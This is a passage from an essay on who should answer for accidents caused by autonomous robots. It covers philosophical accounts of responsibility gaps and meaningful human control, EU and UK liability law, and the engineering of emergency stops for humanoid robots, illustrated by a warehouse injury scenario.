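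The third premise describes a tendency with exceptions. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. A technician could trigger the fault by typing quickly, but the press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, and by then investigators had found the software error. Her cases show that people sometimes blame operators unfairly, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens. After attention turned to the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, she expected people to blame operators unfairly for self-driving car crashes too.

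In the warehouse, the kill switch makes it easy to blame the supervisor. After an accident, investigators could truthfully report that she did not press the button in time. Without a button, they could not have cited that failure, and would probably have asked why the robot was working so close to people.

This criticism applies even without a responsibility gap. At Three Mile Island, for example, the managers who kept the reactor running could plausibly be blamed. But a gap would make scapegoating more tempting, since people who want a culprit and cannot find a deserving one may blame the operator instead. Sparrow has the same worry when he says that armies might unfairly punish the officer who ordered a robot into battle.

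### Oversight as an excuse

Laws that require human oversight can make the problem worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use in making decisions. He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can say that a human will catch the mistakes. When the human misses one, responsibility shifts to frontline staff and away from the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it.

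Green's evidence is about decisions such as whether to grant a benefit or release a defendant, and it does not apply perfectly to robots. A supervisor can often see that a robot is about to hit someone, whereas an official may never find out that a risk score was wrong. But the official may have an hour to think, and the supervisor less than a second. Green's criticism of the incentives seems to apply to both. A warehouse company might defend letting a humanoid work among people by pointing to the supervisor with the stop button, even if it could not defend letting the robot work there unsupervised.

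Green would make the agency justify its use of the algorithm beforehand, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that justification to public review. In the warehouse, the same rule would require the company to test whether supervisors can stop the robot in time, before anyone relies on them to do so. If they cannot, the company would have to separate the robot from the workers or slow it down.

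### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to avoid both the gap and the scapegoat. Campaigners had been using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about armed robots, and the two philosophers wanted to define it precisely. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of human responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and come from their own decision-making process. The adapted version sets two conditions for control over a machine.

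The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. In the warehouse, one such reason is that avoiding an injury matters more than delivering a box quickly. The relevant facts include where the workers are and how far the box sticks out. The robot does not meet the condition if it keeps its arms away from people but does not account for the box it is holding. A supervisor could help meet the condition if she could reliably stop the robot before the box hit anyone, but a sudden turn gives her too little time.

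The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it might affect people. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for what it does. This differs from traceability in the European Parliament's Charter, which concerns records of the robot's decisions. Even a perfect record of the turn would not meet the tracing condition if nobody had understood beforehand that the robot might turn that way.

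Suppose the warehouse supervisor passes an inspector's check that a human is in charge, because she has a working stop button and her employer's authorisation to use it. She may also realise that people will blame her if something goes wrong. But if her training only told her to press the button when the robot does something dangerous, she does not know which situations it handles badly or what a dangerous turn looks like when it begins, so we cannot trace the accident to her in the required sense.

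Perhaps we can trace it to someone else. The manufacturer's test engineer might know that the robot sometimes swings boxes when the shelves are badly arranged, and the warehouse manager might know that the shelves are badly arranged and that people walk past them. If they have never spoken, neither knows enough. The remedy is for the manufacturer to give the manager the test results, and for the manager to keep people out of that aisle until the shelves are tidy. Whoever makes that decision would then know enough to meet the condition, and could fairly be asked about it afterwards.

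Meaningful human control is therefore most useful as a standard to apply before the robot starts work. If nobody met the tracing condition before the accident, the account explains what went wrong but does not identify anyone to blame. It may still be possible to blame the people who let the robot work without checking whether anyone understood it. People can also disagree about whose reasons count and how much someone must understand, since no one can predict every movement of a humanoid.

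### Armed robots

Armed robots are the hardest case because their users want them to hurt people. A United Nations panel's report on Libya in 2020 mentions the Kargu-2 drone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says the drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data connection to its operator. If so, nobody could have stopped it remotely.

Campaigners want to ban offensive weapons that are beyond meaningful human control. If armies obeyed the ban, nobody would have to work out who to blame for what such weapons do. Others think armies can use autonomous weapons and still keep someone responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that we should look for responsibility throughout the military chain of command.

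*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes an attempt to use a robot's software to establish who is responsible for what it does. The robot may fire only if its rules oblige it to, and never if the laws of war forbid it. Before authorising a mission, the operator must confirm that she has had the right training. She must also inspect every rule that could oblige the robot to use lethal force, read why it is there and tick a box to accept it, then consider what ethicists concluded about similar missions in the past. If she later overrides a rule that is preventing the robot from firing, she must expressly accept responsibility for that too.

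The design also deals with Matthias's worry about learning. The robot's ethical rules cannot change during a mission, and they are explicit, so people can read and correct them. At least for the ethical part of the software, the design avoids the responsibility gap by not using the kind of machine Matthias was writing about.

The operator of such a robot is in a better position than the warehouse supervisor because she knows what the robot is supposed to do and has time to refuse. But she can know the rule against attacking soldiers who surrender without knowing whether the robot will recognise a white flag in smoke. If it doesn't, the boxes she ticked would make her look responsible for an error she could not have foreseen, and she would become a moral crumple zone. Arkin and colleagues, who demonstrated a prototype on a military scenario, accept that it would be naive to expect it to solve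 every problem of responsibility. They also hold that the people who write the rules and translate them into code carry great responsibility, which would make the operator less likely to take all the blame.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, proposes relying less on the operator by replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Even a person who is paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and stress and time pressure make mistakes more likely. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

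She wants senior decision-makers to certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and the military would also certify in advance, after rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than a human could. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other well-mapped fixed targets. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it, and that engineers did not yet know how to test them properly. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

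This puts responsibility on people who have time to think, though they can still make mistakes. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. But *Technology and Society* points out that in such cases it is clear who was accountable for choosing the target. It is less clear who would deserve blame if a properly tested weapon chose the wrong one. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes as a human pilot is safer, but nobody may have foreseen the mistakes it still makes.

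The US Department of Defense combined control with prior approval in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a human to approve every shot. Many autonomous weapons needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before the armed forces could use them. These officials had to consider, among other things, whether the weapon would break off an attack or ask for instructions if it could not carry out the operator's intentions.

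The directive exempted some weapons from this review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. All the reviewers worked for the department that wanted the weapon, so the review was less independent than certification by an outside body. Even so, it put named people with real power in charge of the decision. If an approved weapon later bombed surrendering soldiers, investigators could ask the reviewers what the tests had shown. The reviewers would deserve blame if they had ignored signs that the weapon could not recognise a surrender, but perhaps not if the tests had shown no such signs.

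## The case that liability law should settle who answers

If the makers of the warehouse robot didn't ignore any warning signs, there may be nobody to blame, but the worker with the broken shoulder still needs an income while she recovers. People who hold the third view think the law can decide in advance who must pay and explain, based on each party's role. For example, it can make manufacturers pay for injuries their defective robots cause. A court then has to determine who made the robot and whether it was defective, but not whether anyone could have pressed a kill switch in time.

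On this view, the safeguards don't have to establish who is to blame, but they are still worth having because they prevent some accidents and leave useful records.

### Responsibility by role

Nyholm's argument against the responsibility gap starts from the idea that robots rarely act alone. He imagines an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank. The child carries the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but we hold the adult responsible because he started it, supervises it and would give new orders if necessary. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots are similar to the child, since the people who give them their goals can also stop or change the robots. Armies and engineers put real robots on the battlefield, though a robot that appeared there out of nowhere might create a gap.

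The adult in this example intended the robbery, whereas nobody at the warehouse intended a broken shoulder. Another of Nyholm's examples is closer: a parent tells a small child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the child does it properly. If the child swings the rake and hits a neighbour, the parent should apologise and explain, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have foreseen. So Nyholm's argument is a strong account of who must answer, but a weaker one of who is to blame.

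Nyholm would look for the responsible human by asking who can start or stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. He adds that people can be responsible because of their role or because they own the machine. In the warehouse, the supervisor can stop the robot, the operator decides what it should do, and the manufacturer understands it best. Nyholm does not try to settle how to divide responsibility in such cases. He also accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots altogether.

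The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard also resist the idea of a gap. Himmelreich describes weaker and stronger ways of connecting a person to what a robot does. Champagne and Tonkens (2023) reply in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* that if anyone can make such a connection, the robot was not truly autonomous. But they concede a lot with this reply, because it leaves a gap only for robots much more independent than a humanoid that carries boxes where its operator sends it.

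Tigard thinks our practices of holding others responsible can adapt to machines, and that we should often direct "reparative measures" at robots even though they cannot suffer as we do. Champagne and Tonkens compare this approach to what happened in the French town of Falaise in 1386, when people put a man's clothes on a pig that had harmed infants and hanged it in public. They worry that the real culprits will escape blame while people focus on the robot. Correcting the warehouse robot's software is worthwhile because it would protect the next worker, but it would not compensate the worker who was injured.

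### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens want someone to agree publicly, before an autonomous robot is switched on, to answer for whatever it does. They call this a blank check because the person signs without knowing what the consequences will be. In 2015 they proposed it for war, where a senior military or political figure would sign. They now want it for all autonomous robots.

They think it would be unjust to pick someone to blame without that person's consent, whether before or after the accident. Waiting for a volunteer afterwards is no better, because the volunteer may have had nothing to do with the robot, or no one may come forward. If someone has to sign for the robot before it is used, someone is always answerable, and that person has a reason to demand more testing or leave the robot switched off.

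The philosopher Maximilian Kiener agrees that people can make themselves answerable in this way, but denies that they can make themselves blameworthy. In his view, blame is fitting only when a person is at fault, and saying that you accept the blame does not put you at fault. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have run without the signature, and that the person who signed knew it might hurt somebody. They think this indirect fault is enough to justify blame when the person has consented to it.

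Kiener seems to be right about blame. One of Champagne and Tonkens's own examples of vouching is a parent who guarantees a grown-up child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parent owes the bank money but has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an executive who signs for a humanoid after thorough testing owes the injured worker an explanation, and perhaps money if she promised that too. If she signed without reading the test results, she deserves blame for her carelessness, and would have deserved it even without the signature.

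The proposal also depends on the signature being voluntary. Champagne and Tonkens count taking a job with clearly defined duties as accepting those duties. A warehouse company could therefore write responsibility for whatever the robot does into the supervisor's contract, and she might sign because she needs the wages. She would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine she had little control over. Requiring the signature of someone who can keep the robot out of the building would be fairer.

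### What the worker would have to prove

Liability law can make a company pay even if no one volunteers, and a company is more likely than a supervisor to have the money. How much this helps the worker depends on what she has to prove.

An injured person who brings a fault claim must show that somebody's carelessness caused her injury. She might argue that the operator gave the supervisor too many robots to watch. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament observed that existing law could hold a human liable if that person could have foreseen and avoided the robot's harmful behaviour. These requirements are close to the philosophers' conditions for blame, so a fault claim will tend to fail in the same cases that worry Matthias.

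Under strict liability as Parliament described it, she would need to show only that she was hurt and that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury. Parliament also described a "risk management" approach, which makes the person best able to reduce the risk liable, whether or not that person was negligent. In the warehouse, that person could be the operator, who can close the aisle, or the manufacturer, who can change the software. Parliament left the choice of approach to the Commission.

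Product liability is strict only in that the worker does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. She still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This is easy if the robot's arm falls off, but harder if the robot makes a strange turn once in 100,000 hours, because the manufacturer can argue that no machine is perfect and that this one is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Her lawyers might need to examine software that only the manufacturer has.

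There is some evidence that claimants struggle with this even when no robot is involved. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has cited reports that people find it hard to win product liability claims in practice.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985 and applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. It would cover a Digit 5 sold in the EU in 2027, but not an older humanoid already on the market.

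Software now counts as a product, whether it is inside the robot or runs in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The worker can claim from the company that made the humanoid and from the supplier of any defective software that made it unsafe. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer. Any one of the liable companies can be required to pay her the full amount, and the companies can argue afterwards about their shares. She therefore does not have to work out how responsibility is divided among the many people and organisations that contributed to the robot.

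Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product such as Matthias's galloping robot dog is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it comes from software they control. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates. Someone else who substantially modifies a robot and then puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer, so a warehouse company that retrained its humanoids without permission might take on that liability without realising it.

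The preamble is only a guide to interpreting the rules, so the worker still has to prove a defect. But this argument, unlike the one about blame, does not depend on whether an engineer could have foreseen the turn.

The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to shift liability to the supervisor. The manufacturer must expect some foreseeable misuse, and the preamble's examples include a machine user who loses concentration. If the robot was defective, the supervisor's failure to press the button does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker. A court may reduce the payment only if the worker, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault, for example by climbing over a barrier.

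### Getting at the evidence

The directive's rules on evidence may help the worker most. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. She might start with a video of the accident and a medical report, then ask for the robot's logs and the results of earlier tests. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

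The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It must also presume a defect if the worker shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A humanoid swinging a box into a passer-by looks like another, but the manufacturer might reply that all the robot's parts were working as designed.

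If none of these presumptions applies, and technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the worker has to show only that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she would not have to explain how the robot's software works. A similar presumption can help her prove that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

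The Machinery Regulation gives a person injured by a robot no right to see its safety records, but under the Product Liability Directive she can ask a court for them. If the robot could not make a record the law required, the court should presume it was defective. Product liability can therefore produce some answerability as well as money.

How soon workers can use the rules depends on where they live. People generally can't bring a claim against a private company under a directive until their country has implemented it in national law, and the deadline for that was 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Matheson's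 *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Ireland still had not published a draft.

### Whether a certificate is a defence

Under the directive, neither obeying the safety rules nor holding a certificate is a general defence. The court must take the relevant safety requirements into account, so proof that the humanoid met them would help the manufacturer. But the robot can meet every requirement and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Compliance is a complete defence only if it caused the defect, as it might if the law had required the robot to make the turn that broke the worker's shoulder. Breaking a safety rule therefore hurts a manufacturer in court more than following one helps. The directive does not provide for suing the certifier.

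The development risk defence is a bigger obstacle for the worker. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was on sale or under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Even so, the defence brings something like the responsibility gap back into the law. The manufacturer might say that no test then available could have revealed the turn. The worker could answer that everyone knew learning robots sometimes behave unexpectedly, and that the defect was the lack of a safety system to handle such behaviour. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

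Countries may remove this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The same worker's claim might therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

### Claims against whoever uses the robot

The directive covers the liability of manufacturers and suppliers. It does not make the warehouse operator liable for using a defective robot carelessly, so the worker would have to bring that claim under national law. In many countries she could also claim from a workers' compensation scheme, which typically pays without proof of fault.

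The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of these fault claims easier to prove. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider debate about over-regulation. An employee who suspects that her employer put a safe robot in an unsafe place may therefore have a harder case than one whose employer bought a defective robot.

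### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom has chosen to assign criminal responsibility for self-driving vehicles by role. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in a position to control an authorised vehicle while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge". With some exceptions, that person does not commit an offence if the vehicle drives badly. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* expects this usually to be the manufacturer or developer. In that case, Tesla could not respond to a crash by blaming the customer, as it did in 2016.

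The law can do this fairly because of how it defines autonomy. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the definition, under which a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Under the Act, therefore, nobody has to watch for hours and then take the blame for reacting too slowly. The vehicle may still issue what the Act calls a transition demand, a request for a person to take over within a set time. If that time is too short, the handover could go badly, as it did on Flight 447.

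A similar law for warehouses would hold either the supervisor or the manufacturer responsible for a humanoid robot's movements. If the robot needs a supervisor who is ready to stop it at any moment, it is not autonomous enough to relieve her of responsibility. If it can work without her, the manufacturer is responsible.

Most of this is still a plan. Official copies of the Act mark the user-in-charge's protection as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. The government had wanted the whole system to work from 2026 but postponed it to late 2027, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

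The UK's main law on compensation is the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In *Liability to Licensing*, Simmons & Simmons expects this law to remain the basis of civil liability for automated driving. British law is less settled for other robots. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, as the EU now does. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

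### Insurance and electronic persons

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it has gone bankrupt. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some categories of robots, backed by a fund for accidents that no policy covered. Parliament wanted this insurance to cover everyone in the chain who might be responsible, unlike car insurance, which covers what drivers do. The new directive does not require insurance. It allows, but does not oblige, member states to compensate victims through national schemes if nobody can pay.

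There is also a moral argument for insurance. As Nyholm explains, the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin think drivers of automated cars cannot stay attentive enough to prevent rare accidents. They argue it would be unfair to hold responsible only the unlucky drivers whose cars hit someone, because everyone who uses such a car creates the same risk. They would make all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. The argument fits the warehouse less well, because some operators create much more risk than others by letting people walk past the robots, though insurers could charge those operators higher premiums.

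Parliament's idea of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" went further, because the robot itself would have owed the compensation. But a robot has no money unless humans give it some, so the worker would have been claiming from a fund. Parliament separately suggested that manufacturers, owners or users who paid into a fund might have limited liability. Together, these ideas could have left her able to claim only from a nearly empty account in the robot's name, and not from the company that built it.

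The idea went no further, and in 2020 Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. The new directive makes manufacturers and other businesses liable, and neither contracts nor national laws may cap what they owe an injured person.

### Compensation as a price

If we rely on liability law, companies may treat compensation as a cost of doing business. Suppose better sensors for a fleet of humanoids would cost €2 million and prevent ten injuries, each costing €100,000 in compensation. A company that cared only about money would do without the sensors and pay the €1 million. It would save even more if some of the injured workers never made a claim.

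This is a good objection to relying on compensation alone, which should be combined with penalties that a company cannot simply budget for. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, for example, provides for the suspension or withdrawal of a vehicle's authorisation as well as civil sanctions. A manufacturer whose vehicles are no longer allowed to drive themselves could lose far more than it would pay to a few victims. Safety rules backed by inspections could have a similar effect for warehouse robots, so the third view depends on certification more than it first appears to.

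Even generous compensation may leave people feeling that justice has not been done. Champagne and Tonkens doubt that repaying the victim would be enough. Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish somebody for what a robot did but nobody is an appropriate target. Nyholm thinks many people would find a tax or compulsory insurance insufficient to fill this gap. Defenders of liability law can reply that wanting to punish somebody does not show that anybody deserves it, and that compensation helps an injured worker more than punishing a scapegoat does.

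Settlements are a harder problem for the case for liability law. The directive's right to disclosure applies once a claim is before a court. If the manufacturer's insurer makes the worker a good offer the week after the accident, she may sensibly take it, and nobody will have to tell her why the robot turned.

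## Does stopping a robot make it safe?

Once the warehouse robot has begun its turn, the kill switch is the only one of the three safeguards that can still prevent an injury. The case for the switch rests on the assumption that stopping a robot makes it safe. This is nearly always true of a robotic arm on a factory floor, but a humanoid may fall over when stopped, and a driverless car may stop on a railway line. If stopping can also hurt someone, the supervisor has to choose between two dangers, and the button gives her less control than it seems to.

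### From the button to the standstill

Engineers divide an emergency stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe these stages in a reference design from Siemens, their employer, for conventional machines. Detection begins when somebody presses the button. The button sends two signals, and an input module compares them to detect a single broken contact. In the evaluation stage, a fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, determines that the machine must stop. In the reaction stage, the controller opens two contactors, the heavy-duty switches that carry power to the motors. Either contactor can cut the power, so the machine still stops if the other sticks.

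The stop category in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 determines how a machine stops. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine brakes or coasts to a halt. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine and then cuts the power, which suits a heavy arm that would otherwise coast too far. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the machine ends up without power and needs neither energy nor software to stay safe.

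The machine must also stay stopped until someone resets it by hand. Releasing the button must not restart it, because a technician may have climbed in to find out what went wrong. In the humanoid work cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator has to clear the area, release the button and then confirm the restart on a control panel. These steps protect the technician only if the operator checks that nobody is inside before restarting the machine.

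ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, treats the stop button as a supplement to other protection, because people may not notice the danger and reach the button in time. Designers should therefore first remove the hazard or keep people away from it, for example with a fence or a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when anyone breaks one. A warehouse company that let a humanoid robot walk among its staff because a supervisor had a stop button would be using the button as its main protection, which ISO 13850 rules out.

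### How often the stop fails

A stop fails dangerously if the machine keeps running when it should not. Performance level d allows fewer than one such failure in a million hours, and level e fewer than one in ten million. Engineers work out the rate from how long the parts last, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and whether one event could disable both copies of a duplicated part.

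For the Siemens reference design, Ding and colleagues give 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours for detection, 5 for evaluation and 1.45 for reaction. The total is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years. A company running 1,000 of these machines day and night could expect one dangerous failure roughly every 15 years.

The rate is calculated from component data and depends on the method used. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard, the same equipment has 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 9,200 years, mainly because that standard's method gives the contactors a rate five times as high. Both results are well within level e. They are good evidence that the button will cut the power, and since a conventional machine is harmless without power, little else needs proving.

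### How much room a stop needs

A stop takes time, and people keep walking while it happens. The standard ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking. T is the time from when the person breaks the beam until the machine stops moving. C allows for how far a hand or arm can pass through the curtain before a beam detects it. For a curtain that can detect objects at least d millimetres thick, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres.

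Ding and colleagues measured or looked up each part of T for their work cell, where a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, carries a one-inch cube between two stations beside a conveyor. The cell measures 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain guards the open side.

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module registers the signal | 10 ms |
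| Safety controller runs its program | 40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 39 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 1,120 ms |

T is therefore about 1.1 seconds. If the curtain can detect anything at least 30 millimetres thick, C is 128 millimetres, and S is 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres, or about 1.9 metres.

A cautious designer would allow 192 milliseconds for the radio message instead of 39. The link has a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, so a message could take almost that long without setting it off. With the longer time, T is about 1.27 seconds and S about 2.2 metres.

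Even a distance of 2.2 metres is enough only if the robot is not moving towards the person. At 0.5 metres per second, the maximum speed that China's new standard recommends near people, a humanoid would cover another 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds. If it then fell forwards, its reach could extend further by roughly its own height.

The worker in the warehouse was close enough for the box to hit her. If that robot also needed a second to stop, the box would probably have broken her shoulder even if the supervisor had pressed the button the instant the turn began. In that case, the manager's decision to let people and the robot use the same aisle was the one that mattered.

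### What replaces the power cut

The robot's legs account for about nine-tenths of the 1.1 seconds, and they are the part of the chain that nobody can yet certify. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Ding and colleagues therefore left the contactors out of their cell. The stop message travels by radio to a program on the G1's onboard computer, which sends the walking software a command to halt and stand still.

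Ding and colleagues call the result the fail-passive gap. Conventional machines are fail-passive, meaning that they become safe when the power goes off. A standing humanoid is safe only while its balancing software works, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. Its onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating. An engineer can calculate a total failure rate for the reference machine by adding 1.45 failures per billion hours for the contactors. There is no equivalent figure for the humanoid, so the chain as a whole has no failure rate or performance level, however good the button and controller are.

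The gap would remain even if the software never crashed. A robot with one foot in the air usually can't freeze. It has to put the foot down where it can keep its balance, so the shortest possible stop depends on when in its stride the command arrives. Braking too hard can tip the robot over, so a faster stop is not always safer. Even after the robot has stopped, a failed sensor or a hard shove can make it fall.

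Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to a category 1 stop. But unless the power eventually goes off, the halt better fits the definition of category 2, which IEC 60204-1 does not accept for an emergency stop. A robot that sat down and then cut its own power would fit category 1. Digit 5 is supposed to be able to sit down when a person comes too close, although it would still depend on its software while lowering itself.

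Other manufacturers have tried to make the fall less dangerous or to prevent it. David Reger, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low down in the base. Cutting the power is again a workable way to stop a robot like that, because it will not fall. But it can't climb stairs or step over things, and those abilities are much of the reason for giving a robot legs.

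The gap also affects who is responsible for an accident. Contactors cut the power when someone stops a conventional machine, but a humanoid still relies on the manufacturer's balancing software after a supervisor stops it, at what may be the worst possible moment. If the robot then falls on somebody, the supervisor has followed her training, and the manufacturer has to explain the failure. At present, the manufacturer could not provide a certified failure rate.

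### What the trials have found

Ding and colleagues tested what the G1 did when it lost contact with the safety controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the wired link and stopped the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The longest time, 1.3 seconds, exceeds both values of T above and gives an S of 2.2 metres.

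Twelve successes out of 12 are encouraging, but a robot that falls in one stop out of five would still get this result about 7% of the time. The G1 is also small, weighing about 35 kilograms against 129 for Digit 5, and a one-inch cube does little to upset its balance. Ding and colleagues have left full measurements of stopping distance at different speeds for a later study.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, mostly in simulation, for *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They trained software to bring a G1 to a standstill by issuing stop commands at random moments while a simulated robot walked or ran. Then they started the simulated robot in positions and at speeds taken from recordings of human movement, and told it to stop immediately. It succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts and failed in about 6,400. The success rate dropped at speeds between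 2 and 3 metres per second but stayed above 94% at lower speeds, which would include a warehouse humanoid moving at walking pace.

Long and colleagues also taught the robot to recognise when it should not try to stay upright. It estimates the probability that a stop will succeed and how close it is to falling. It attempts a standing stop only if both estimates have been good for five readings in a row, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise its motors only resist movement, and it goes down. In one simulated test, this rule wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed, and rejected almost 10% of those that would have succeeded. A controlled fall probably does less damage than an uncontrolled one, but it is still worse for anyone standing next to the robot than a standing stop.

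On a real G1, Long and colleagues ran five movements of increasing difficulty, 30 times each, and counted 3, 1, 1, 1 and 28 failures. Their paper also gives a failure rate of 50% for the fourth movement, which cannot be right if it failed once in 30 attempts. They had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the same estimates they were testing. The three failures on the easiest movement may be the most worrying result, since the easy movements failed in only 9 of 510 trials in simulation. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in sensing, contact with the ground and delays.

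A robot can also hurt someone while it stops, even if it stays on its feet. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, had a G1 humanoid pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it across the work area and put it down. They simulated emergency stops from different moments in this task. When they spread the moments evenly over the task, about 28% of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the feet stayed in place but the upper body hit something while moving to the stopping posture, because the stopping software didn't account for what was nearby. Most of these failures happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A humanoid carrying a box might hit a passing worker in the same way.

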